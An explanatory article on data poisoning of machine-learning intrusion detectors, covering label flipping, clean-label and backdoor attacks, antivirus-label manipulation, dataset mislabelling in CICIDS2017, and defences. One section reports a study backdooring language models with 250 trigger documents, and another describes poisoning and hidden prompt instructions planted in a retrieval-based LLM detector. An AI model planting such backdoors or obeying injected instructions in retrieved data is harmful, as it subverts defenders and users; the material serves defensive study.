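# Data poisoning of machine-learning intrusion detectors: how training data becomes contaminated and how defenders can find and limit it

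## What an intrusion detector learns from, and what contamination does to it

An intrusion detector examines network traffic or a computer's activity and flags likely attacks. Many detectors match what they observe against signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) reports that this method works on known attacks but struggles with new ones. With machine learning, engineers instead supply recorded examples, and a program derives the decision rule from them.

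Some of those examples are wrong. Contamination is any wrong or hostile material in a training set, whatever its cause. Poisoning is contamination that someone causes on purpose to change what the detector learns. Mislabelling occurs when the defender's own staff, tools or data suppliers attach a wrong label without hostile intent.

Accidental errors and deliberate poisoning can look identical in a data file, but they do not do equal damage. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) studied Polygraph, a program that derived signatures for computer worms from a pool of suspicious traffic. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the pool was noise. The paper showed that noise designed to mislead the program could defeat it at about 50%. A detector's tolerance for accidental errors is therefore a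 poor guide to how well it will withstand an attacker.

### From traffic to a trained model

Computers send data in small units called packets. Monitoring software groups the packets of one connection into a flow, a summary record with fields such as duration, ports, packet count and byte count. Engineers choose or compute the model's inputs, called features, from these fields. Examples include bytes per second and the number of recent connections from the same address. A flow record omits the transmitted content, so two connections with different purposes can produce nearly the same record. Some detectors use packet headers or the content itself instead of flow records.

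A supervised classifier, which learns from examples marked benign or malicious, also needs a label for every flow, and labels take a lot of work to produce. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song on learning from hostile data, describes the usual arrangement. An initial classifier sorts the raw samples into an innocuous pool and a suspicious pool, and the learner derives a faster or more accurate classifier from the two. The initial classifier may be a heavily instrumented server that recognises break-ins reliably but runs slowly, or a crude rule, such as treating every host that opens too many connections as hostile. Any samples it misclassifies go into the wrong pool.

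Training is then a search for the rule that fits the labelled records best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common form, in which the program looks for the rule *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f).

Here *x* stands for the features of a record and *y* for its label. The loss ℓ is larger when the rule's answer differs from the label, ρ penalises complicated rules, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each training record adds one term to the sum. A record with the wrong label adds less for rules that reproduce the wrong label than for rules that classify the record correctly, and the program has no other information that would reveal the error.

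Most learning methods also assume that the data a detector receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Networks constantly break this assumption as companies install new software, staff change their habits, and attackers change their methods. Defenders respond by retraining on some or all of the accumulated records. This keeps the detector current but also gives an attacker repeated chances to add material to the training data, as *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) points out for systems that train continuously.

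### How wrong data harms each type of detector

A supervised classifier divides the space of possible flows into a benign region and a malicious one. If a faulty tool marks a few thousand port scans (probes for open services) as benign, training moves the boundary so that similar scans later pass without an alarm. The reverse error, marking benign flows as malicious, produces false alarms. Both public datasets and private feeds contain labelling mistakes. UGR'16, a widely used public collection of traffic, contained one. In label flipping, an attacker causes records to be labelled as the opposite of what they are.

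An anomaly detector trains only on traffic presumed normal and flags departures from it. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal traffic, the network rebuilds normal flows accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the rebuilding error serves as the alarm score. If the training traffic includes an attack, the network learns to rebuild that too, so its error on the attack falls and the detector treats the attack as normal. If the defender sets the alarm threshold from the training errors, attack records with large errors can also raise the threshold. Both effects can occur without anyone falsifying a label, because the attack only has to be under way while the sensor is recording.

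Correct labels do not fully protect a supervised learner either. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker shapes records but does not control their labels. Newsome and colleagues demonstrated this against the part of Polygraph that built a signature from the byte strings common to all captured copies of a worm. The early copies of their simulated worm carried extra, useless strings. Every copy was correctly labelled as a worm, so these strings entered the signature, and later copies without them no longer matched it. Polygraph could have stopped the ordinary worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines, but the worm with the misleading strings reached 33%.

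### What poisoning can achieve, and how evasion differs

The simplest effect of poisoning is a general loss of accuracy. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrates this in SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and misclassified legitimate mail. Users notice such damage quickly and may switch the filter off, which can be the attacker's aim.

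Poisoning can also make a detector fail on one chosen target while it performs normally elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends spam containing words likely to appear in a rival's bid, so that the recipient's filter will send the bid to the spam folder. When the simulated attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. An intruder usually wants the opposite error, in which the detector classifies hostile traffic as benign. Barreno and colleagues call that an integrity violation, and they call the blocking of legitimate traffic an availability violation.

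A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the detector give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a pattern called the trigger is present. In flow data, the trigger might be an unusual combination of packet count and duration. Targeted poisoning affects cases the attacker picked beforehand, whereas a backdoor works on any traffic the attacker can add the trigger to. Routine testing tends to miss a backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger.

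In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the traffic sent to a trained detector and leaves its training data unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) summarises an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward on a detector of connection-request floods. Manipulating three properties of the traffic, including packet rate and payload size, could cut detection from 100% to 0%. An audit of the training data would not have revealed the attack. A backdoor attack can resemble evasion because the attacker also alters traffic after training, but the alteration works only because poisoned records trained the detector to respond to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts evasion and poisoning in separate categories. Under poisoning it lists availability, targeted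 and backdoor attacks, which correspond to the effects described above, and model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model rather than its data.

### Early attacks

Researchers worked out most of these ideas on worm-signature generators and spam filters between 2006 and 2008. Besides the two attacks on Polygraph, Chung and Mok showed in 2006 and 2007 that an attacker could make Autograph, another signature generator, write rules that blocked legitimate traffic. The work on SpamBayes followed in 2008. Researchers also studied the poisoning of anomaly detectors. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites work on simple ones from 2006, 2009 and 2010, and extends poisoning to the support vector machine, a widely used type of supervised classifier. Researchers later applied the same methods to learned network detectors. Li and colleagues, whose experiments Alatwi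 and Morisset describe, trained a substitute for the target detector on synthetic records, crafted poison against the substitute, and then used the poison on several types of classifier with three network datasets. Much of the literature on network detectors, however, concerns evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to mislead a trained model. Evasion is also the main subject of Alatwi and Morisset's review of 61 papers.

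### Measuring a detector

A defender needs to count a detector's errors by type to judge whether contamination has harmed it. The table shows invented results for 100,000 flows, of which 2% are hostile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile flows | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Benign flows | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hostile flows that the detector flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are hostile, here 1,600 of 2,580, or 0.62. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.70. It is low whenever either is low. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that the detector flags, here 980 of 98,000, or 1%.

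Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.6%. A detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 98%, only 0.6 of a percentage point lower, because it would be right about all 98,000 benign flows. Its recall would be zero because it would miss all 2,000 hostile ones. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a useful detector from a useless one here. Precision also needs care because it depends on the mix of traffic. If only 0.2% of the flows were hostile, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 0.14.

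The relevant measure for targeted poisoning and backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test cases that the poisoned detector gets wrong in the intended way. Suppose the attacker targets 50 of the 2,000 hostile flows. A clean detector with a recall of 0.80 would miss about 10 of them anyway. If the poisoned detector misses 45, the attack success rate is 90%, but overall recall falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, and accuracy falls by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. An attack success rate means little without the clean detector's failure rate on the same cases, here 20%.

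These figures all assume that the test labels are right. If the test records come from the same contaminated feed as the training records, a detector that has learned the feed's errors will score well for repeating them. Defenders therefore need a trusted reference set, a small set of data whose origin and labels someone has checked independently of the training feed. It also helps them judge whether sanitisation (removing or correcting suspect records before training) has improved the detector.

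### Why a poisoning rate needs a count

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of training records that the attacker has added or altered. The rate alone can mislead because it doesn't show how many records the attacker must add or alter. A rate of 0.1% is 10 records in a set of 10,000 but 100,000 in a set of 100 million.

The percentage of contaminated data also depends on the unit being counted. In the SpamBayes experiments, 101 attack messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, were enough to make the filter worthless to most users. But the messages were so long that at 204 messages, or 2%, Nelson and colleagues calculated that the attack contained between six and seven times as many words and other tokens as the entire original data set. Flow data have a similar problem, since one long file transfer may be a single flow while a scan of a thousand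 ports can produce a thousand flows.

The strongest evidence for reporting absolute counts of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then tested whether the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish.

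The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A defender who dismissed any rate below a threshold such as 0.01% would have missed all of these attacks. The count also mattered more than the rate when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

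An older theoretical result does depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. Barreno and colleagues cite a proof by Kearns and Li that uses a standard mathematical model of learning. In that model, an attacker with full control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general keep the learner from reaching an error rate of ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 2%, that is just under 2% of the examples. The two findings are compatible because they concern attackers with different aims. An attacker who wants to ruin general accuracy needs enough poisoned records to outweigh the clean records of ordinary cases. A rare trigger hardly occurs in clean data, which plausibly explains why adding more clean data dilutes it so little.

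None of this has been shown for flow classifiers. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and poisoning a detector that reads a few dozen numbers per flow may take far fewer than 250 records, or far more. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. It also argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of examples they could insert than by the difficulty of getting any material they control into a training set. For an intrusion detector, that difficulty depends on who can write to the traffic records and the labels.

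## Tracing where records and labels come from and who can change them

The first step in keeping a detector trustworthy is to list every source that feeds its training set. A company might retrain its detector every week on flows from its own sensors, labels from closed alerts, and a public dataset that someone downloaded two years earlier. Each source has a different owner, and an attacker who can corrupt one may have no access to the others.

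### What to record about each source

For each source, the inventory should list who can add, alter or delete records, who sets the label, and how soon the data reaches training. It should list adding separately from altering and deleting because adding usually takes far less access. Anyone who can send traffic past a sensor can add a record, but changing a stored record requires access to the database. The label also needs its own entry because the person or program that assigns it often doesn't collect the traffic. The riskiest sources are those where one party can both add a record and set its label, because that party can flip labels alone.

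A delay between collecting records and training on them gives defenders time to check them. If a detector retrains every night, a poisoned flow may influence it before any analyst has looked at the traffic. Waiting can also improve labels, because antivirus vendors revise their verdicts on new files and a second scan some weeks later may give a different result.

Defenders also need to trace labels past the immediate supplier. VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines, is a common source of labels for malware detectors. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, took their labels from VirusTotal results. A company that trains on EMBER and also buys VirusTotal reports is therefore getting labels from the same source through two suppliers.

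### The usual routes into a training set

| Route | Who can add, alter or delete records | Who sets the label | How soon the data reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sent into a monitored network | Anyone who can reach the network can add flows; altering or deleting them takes access to the stored records | The defender's tools or staff, or a general assumption that the traffic is normal | At the next retraining, possibly within a day |
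| Public datasets | The publisher, and anyone able to replace the copy on a download site | The publisher, often with another tool's output | When the defender adopts a new version |
| Shared malware samples | Anyone with permission to upload can add files | Usually antivirus engines | At the next import |
| Antivirus verdicts | Vendors can revise them; outsiders can influence them by submitting altered files | The engines, combined by a rule that the dataset's builder chooses | With the samples, though revisions may come later |
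| Analysts' decisions | Analysts, and anyone who takes over an analyst's account | The analyst | At the next retraining |
| Insiders | Staff and contractors with write access can add, alter and delete | The same people, if their access covers labels | At the next retraining, and possibly after the checks have already run |
| Third-party models | The supplier, and anyone able to replace the model file | The supplier, whose labels the buyer may never see | Before the model reaches the buyer |

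Analysts also mislabel records by accident, and these errors enter the training set by the same route as hostile labels. When networks train one detector jointly, a partner can also send a poisoned update to the model itself.

Third-party models are hard to inventory because the buyer usually cannot inspect the records behind them. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) left out poisoning through such models on the grounds that security companies increasingly distrust outside suppliers. Earlier interviews suggest that organisations in general were less cautious. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Ten of these bought machine learning as a service, and only two built their systems from scratch. One respondent expected the service provider to supply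 algorithms that could withstand attack.

Trend Micro, which sells security products, reports finding 1,453 AI models in container registries (online stores of packaged software) and says that attackers could exploit weaknesses in them. The figure counts models that someone could replace, whether or not anyone has done so.

### What an outsider can do to traffic records

A sensor records whatever crosses the network, so an outsider who sends traffic adds to the data. Removing or changing a stored record requires access to the defender's systems. An attacker who controls a machine inside the network can also stop or change that machine's traffic, but not the traffic of other machines.

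In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could insert connections but could not remove or modify existing ones, and had no control over labels. The inserted traffic also had to be valid, with packet lengths within the permitted range and protocols on plausible ports.

The effect of these limits depends on how the defender turns traffic into features. In one version of the study's detectors, each training record summarised the connections that one internal machine made through one destination port within 30 seconds. Its features included the number of connections and the sum, minimum and maximum of their packets, bytes and durations. Extra connections can raise a count, sum or maximum and lower a minimum, but they cannot do the reverse. If a machine made 40 connections in the window, the attacker can raise the count to 60 but cannot reduce it to 20. A backdoor trigger must therefore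 consist of added traffic, which the defender can look for.

Attackers are also limited because they don't control the labels. An attacker who wants the detector to accept port scans can't get them labelled benign just by sending them, unless the labelling is careless. The attacker has to put the trigger in traffic that the defender will label benign anyway, and hope that training associates the trigger with the benign class.

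The attacker also needs some knowledge of the data. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker a small set of labelled traffic similar to the defender's. In some versions of the attack, the attacker also queried the detector to find which features mattered most, but on average these versions did no better than those that estimated feature importance from the attacker's own data. Restricting access to the detector is therefore weak protection against this kind of attack.

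The limits make poisoning harder but do not prevent it. On recorded traffic from a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), an attack reached a 70% success rate against one type of classifier with the trigger in 0.1% of the training records.

### When an outsider can steer the labels

An outsider who cannot edit labels can still cause label flipping by supplying records that they predict the labeller will get wrong. Automatic labelling makes this easier because the attacker can test files against the same tools the defender uses.

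*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for Android with a framework called AndroVenom. It produces harmless apps that antivirus engines consistently label as malicious, and the attacker can choose which malware family the engines name. As Yang and colleagues explain, AndroVenom relies on a part of the app that antivirus engines examine but common learned detectors ignore. A detector trained on such an app receives a harmless program's features with a malicious label. Defenders can check for this weakness by comparing which parts of an app their labelling tool and detector examine.

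Yang and colleagues removed the need for such a blind spot with their framework, Bi-Iocane. It exploits the fact that antivirus engines still rely heavily on stored patterns, while a learned detector typically bases its verdict on features drawn from much of the file. An alteration can therefore reverse an engine's verdict and leave the detector's features almost unchanged. Once the altered file enters the training set, those features carry the wrong label. With enough such files, the detector misclassifies the unaltered original.

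The experiments used 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and eight detectors that represented programs in six different ways. Thirteen antivirus engines supplied the labels. A file was labeled malicious if at least one engine classified it as malicious, and benign otherwise.

The researchers chose as targets 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that the clean detectors classified correctly. They then added poisoned files for every target and retrained each detector from scratch. The table gives the average attack success rate across the eight detectors, first with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and then with labels from all 13 engines.

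| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set, per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Success, Microsoft Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

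The study's main result is an average success rate of 92.08% with a budget of 0.06% of the data per target. However, the training set behind that result held the poison for all 60 targets, about 6,000 files or 3.711% of the data. The researchers also attacked two programs individually, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 poisoned files for the chosen program, all eight detectors misclassified it. The small budget therefore works for a single target, but the evidence for that comes from two programs.

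Using 13 engines instead of one lowered the success rate at every budget, but only by about six percentage points at the largest budget. With 13-engine labels and 100 files per target, the detectors classified 96.66% of the malicious targets as benign and 87.50% of the benign targets as malicious. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the damage, because the detectors' average F1 on clean data, 97.43% before the attack, never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points.

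The researchers then tried six published defences at the largest budget. Five rank training records by how suspicious they look, and the researchers removed the top 5% of each class. The sixth trains separate models on five parts of the data and combines their predictions. Loss-based filtering, which judges records by how the model's error on them behaves during training, worked best against the 13-engine attack, but the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time. The results for the eight detectors average 82.9%, a small discrepancy that does not affect the conclusion. The other five defences left success rates between 83.10% and 86.67%.

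The filters removed more records than the attacker had added, so they could have eliminated all the poison if they had ranked it correctly. They failed because the poisoned files resembled normal training data. Loss-based filtering produced the best result for any single detector, a fall from 100% to 55% on one that treats programs as images.

A smaller test on VirusTotal itself, using 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered malicious ones, gave a mixed result. The benign programs rose from no detections to an average of 25.90. Dataset builders commonly treat a file with about ten detections as malicious, so this confirms that an outsider can get harmless files labelled malicious on the real service.

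The malicious programs' average number of detections fell from 52.40 to 29.43, still enough for a malicious label. The test therefore only suggests that an attacker could get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal. Yang and colleagues estimate that targeting all of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines would require only small changes, but they did not try it.

The experiments also assume that the defender collects the attacker's files. A real pipeline might discard them as duplicates or rescan them later, but the study did not test either safeguard. It covered only Windows programs. A similar weakness could exist where a signature-based detector labels the network flows used to train a machine-learning detector, but these results do not establish that.

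Yang and colleagues recommend several precautions that depend on a good inventory. Builders should record where each sample came from and keep public submissions separate from trusted internal collections. They should limit the number or weight of near-identical files, since the attack needs many variants of each target. If the engines disagree on a file or its label changes abruptly, builders should send it to an analyst or run it in an isolated test environment before using it for training.

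### Detectors that look up past cases

Some experimental detectors use a large language model with a store of labelled past cases. The program converts each new flow into text, retrieves the most similar cases, and gives the model both. Anyone who can write to the store can change the detector's answers without retraining the model. The inventory lists such a store with a delay of zero, because a planted case can affect the next verdict. Once someone finds the planted case, deleting it ends its influence.

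*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack. The store held 2,000 cases, and the model received the five that matched best. The simulated attacker added descriptions of real attacks labeled as benign, so that the model would receive misleading evidence that a new attack was harmless.

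The defence ranks suspicious cases lower but doesn't delete them. Its most important check compares a case's label with its content. A case labelled benign loses rank if it most resembles the typical case of an attack class. Other checks penalise cases that match the new flow poorly or contain text that looks like an instruction to the model. The table gives F1 averaged over ten traffic classes, from about 500 test flows and three repetitions.

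| Poisoning rate in the store | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues report scores relative to an undefended detector with a clean store. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the defended detector recovered fully, but the improvement was smaller than the variation between repetitions. The defence brought no benefit at 5% and lowered the score slightly at higher rates, probably because it also pushed useful clean cases out of the top five. At 30%, the defended detector reached 57% of the clean score, while the undefended one kept 62%. The researchers also calibrated the defence on a clean store, which a defender under attack may not have.

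Retrieving several cases gave more protection. Adding one or two poisoned cases to the store did not change F1, which the researchers attribute to the clean cases retrieved alongside them. In a separate test, they hid instructions to the model inside a retrieved case. This changed 0.6% to 2.4% of verdicts when the model was given five cases, and 35% to 55% when it was given only one.

The detector was weak even without an attack. The language model scored 0.270, while XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.678 on the same flows. In another test, the five retrieved cases included one of the correct class for only 19% of flows. A detector that used its stored cases better might be more vulnerable to false ones, so these results are weak evidence of how many poisoned cases a stronger system could tolerate.

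### Evidence of real attacks

The best-documented attempts to poison a working classifier come from email. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". The spammers could both send the messages and label them through accounts they controlled, which is the most dangerous combination of permissions in an inventory. Bursztein does not report whether the filter's decisions shifted, or by how much.

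Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who submit many reports. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, advises against letting a small group of users or addresses supply most of the training data. Such limits force an attacker to acquire more accounts. The attacker may not need many, though, since the SpamBayes attack by Nelson and colleagues needed only 1% of the training messages.

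MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from VirusTotal in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one ransomware family. According to Hack Liberty's copy of an early version of the entry, someone had submitted many samples within a short time that shared 74% to 98% of their code and had identical compile times. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the samples were machine-made variants of one file and that some could not run.

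Several antivirus vendors nevertheless began to classify the files as that ransomware. The early entry also claims that this poisoned the models used to identify the family, but Hack Liberty's copy lists only "None" under "Source". The case is good evidence that junk files can acquire malicious labels, but much weaker evidence that any model became less accurate as a result. It also shows the value of recording submission times and similarity, since those signs exposed the files.

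In August 2015, Reuters reported a more serious accusation from two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees, who said the company had tricked rival products into flagging harmless files. According to Dark Reading's (2015) summary of the report, the alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged a single public experiment with 20 clean files in 2010, and said it was among the victims when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012.

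The public record does not settle who was right, but it does show that vendors copied one another's verdicts. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes the Reuters account of the 2010 experiment, in which as many as 14 companies declared ten harmless files dangerous within a week and a half of Kaspersky flagging them. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test with slightly modified clean files. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never called them malicious.

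For someone building a training set, this means that 14 matching verdicts may be one engine's judgement copied by 13 others. A rule that requires ten detections offers much less protection if the engines do not decide independently. But these tests are more than a decade old, and vendors may have since changed how they share verdicts.

Siva Kumar and colleagues' survey of practitioners at 28 organisations gives a broader but less detailed picture. When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack, and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. The answers measure concern, and the researchers suggest that publicity about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages, may have influenced them. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, but one security analyst called attacks on machine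 learning "futuristic" and named targeted phishing and ordinary malware as the main threat.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that poisoning and evasion occur in practice, though conventional threats such as stolen resources and poor access control remained the larger concern. Practitioners who dismissed an attack often did so because the way they had deployed their system made it infeasible. An inventory should support this kind of judgement. The survey cannot show how often poisoning affects intrusion detectors, because participants were recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities, and only 10.8% worked in IT security.

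None of these incidents involved a detector trained on network flows. The evidence that such detectors can be poisoned comes from experiments, like those of Severi and colleagues, in which researchers played both attacker and defender. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack would be hard to notice. Of the 25 organisations that gave Siva Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Without incident rates, defenders must rank the routes into a training set by how many people can use each one and how much control it gives over the labels.

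## Auditing labels for the defenders' own mistakes

Wrong labels also get into training sets without an attacker. Researchers have documented these mistakes much better than real poisoning because they could check the labels in public datasets against the recorded packets. Their findings also matter to a company that trains only on its own traffic, since private traffic is often labeled by similar methods.

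### How honest errors arise

Engineers who build a test dataset usually launch the attacks themselves, from known machines at known times. A script labels every flow between attacker and victim in the scheduled window as an attack. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) rates labels from controlled environments as perfect within the laboratory. But the script doesn't check what each flow did, so its labels depend on the accuracy of the schedule and the address fields. If the recorded start time is ten minutes late, the script labels the first ten minutes of the attack as benign.

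The underlying problem is that every flow in a session inherits a label based on evidence about the session as a whole. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?*, found this practice, which they call coarse inheritance, in six of 14 public collections of encrypted traffic. To measure its effect, they took 73,373 sessions from one collection and changed only the source of the labels, keeping the traffic and features fixed. The conflict rate, which reflects how often flows with identical features carry different labels, was 0.42 with inherited labels and 0.017 with labels based on evidence about each connection. No classifier can match both labels when two identical records are labeled differently, so counting such conflicts is a quick first check on any training set. Most of these collections are used to identify applications or websites, but intrusion datasets inherit labels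 in the same way.

Flow-extraction software can cause wrong labels too. If it swaps a flow's source and destination, a labeling script that expects the attacker's address in the source field will label the attack benign. The script will also label a failed attack as a successful one. For example, a password-guessing tool that never gets a connection still produces flows from the attacker's address at the expected time, so the script labels them as password guessing, and the detector learns to identify password guessing by failed connections.

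Attacks can also go unnoticed in background traffic. Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets*, describe how botnet traffic remained in the supposedly normal part of UGR'16. Lists of known hostile addresses help to find such traffic but are never complete. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) used them to label command-and-control traffic, the messages between infected machines and their operators. Thirteen destinations labelled benign, accounting for 1,960 flows (11.2% of the data), were in the same block of 256 addresses as a known hostile server. A neighbouring address doesn't prove that a server is hostile, so anywhere from none to all of these flows could be mislabelled.

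The same study had 62 traffic captures labelled "Cobalt Strike", after a tool that attackers use to control computers. Twenty of them contained no encrypted flows to any listed address. Anyone who copied the capture labels onto the encrypted flows in those 20 would have marked the flows hostile without evidence for any of them.

### Antivirus verdicts, closed alerts and the detector's own output

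Some labels are reasonable when the defender collects them but turn out to be wrong. Few antivirus engines recognise a new malicious file on its first day, so a dataset built from first scans will label some malware benign. If vendors withdraw a false alarm after the dataset's builder has stored it, a benign file stays labelled malicious. These errors carry over to network detectors when engineers label traffic by the verdict on the program that sent it.

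To measure these changes, Zhu and colleagues collected daily VirusTotal verdicts from 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year in a study published in 2020. Requiring a minimum number of detections made a file's label more stable than relying on single engines, although a badly chosen minimum did harm. Some groups of engines also changed their verdicts together, which is further evidence that the verdicts are not independent. Defenders should therefore store the scan date and the individual verdicts with each label, so that they can rescan later to find which labels have changed and apply a different minimum without collecting the files again.

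Closed alerts can also cause labelling errors. An analyst may close an alert because a firewall had already blocked the attack, or because the traffic came from an authorised security test. If the ticket says only "closed, no action" and the retraining script therefore labels the traffic benign, the detector learns to ignore attack traffic. Recording what the traffic was and what the analyst did about it in separate fields prevents this.

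The errors can grow when a detector's own verdicts become labels for the next version. Suppose a company does this with the invented detector from the first section, which flagged 1,600 of 2,000 hostile flows and 980 of 98,000 benign ones. The new training set contains 400 hostile flows labelled benign, and 980 of its 2,580 malicious labels, or 38%, are wrong. Only 1.4% of all the labels are wrong, which could look acceptable. A detector trained on these labels learns to miss the same attacks, and a test on the same labels would not reveal the problem.

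### What researchers found in the CIC datasets

CICIDS2017 and its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, are among the most widely used public datasets for network detectors. CICIDS2017 contains five days of simulated office traffic and attacks, about 2.8 million flows. The institute extracted the flows with its own program, CICFlowMeter.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of the program that grouped packets into flows, inspected the raw packets and rebuilt the dataset. They found that the program closed a flow as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending, although a TCP connection ends only when both sides have finished. The leftover packets became a separate flow, usually of two packets, with the original connection's label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the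 dataset. The program also swapped source and destination in some flows, which caused the labelling script to mark attacks as benign. The published attack times were imprecise, and the researchers had to adjust them to reproduce the original labels.

They then looked for attack flows in which the attacker had sent no data. Apart from port scans, every attack in the dataset needs an established connection and some content, so the researchers relabelled the empty flows as "attempted". The table shows the classes that changed most, with the number of flows after the program was repaired. The F1 scores are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and the final data.

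| Attack class | Flows before relabelling | Flows after relabelling | Share relabelled | F1, original | F1, final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web attack, cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 | 96% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Web attack, password guessing | 1,365 | 151 | 89% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Botnet | 2,208 | 738 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,109 | 1,742 | 66% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
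| Slowloris (denial of service) | 5,707 | 4,001 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All attack classes | 442,952 | 433,849 | 2% | | |

The paper gives the number of attempted flows as 447,362, but the attack classes lose only 9,103 flows between the two stages. The larger number equals the drop in benign flows from the earlier repair, so it is probably a mistake in the table.

The effect of the wrong labels is clearest in the botnet traffic. Infected machines tried to reach their controller, which rejected two out of three connections. The classifier learned to treat the packet that resets a connection as a sign of a botnet, so it recognised failed connections instead of botnet messages. Repairing the program alone lowered F1 on this class from 0.60 to 0.53, and relabelling then raised it to 0.99.

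These gains overstate the harm to a detector in use. The researchers corrected the test labels along with the training labels and counted attempted flows as benign in both, so the test was also easier for the final classifier. The result for cross-site scripting is based on only a few test flows, since only 27 flows remained in the whole class. The weighted average F1 was 0.99 for all versions of the dataset, so anyone who looked only at the average would have seen no problem.

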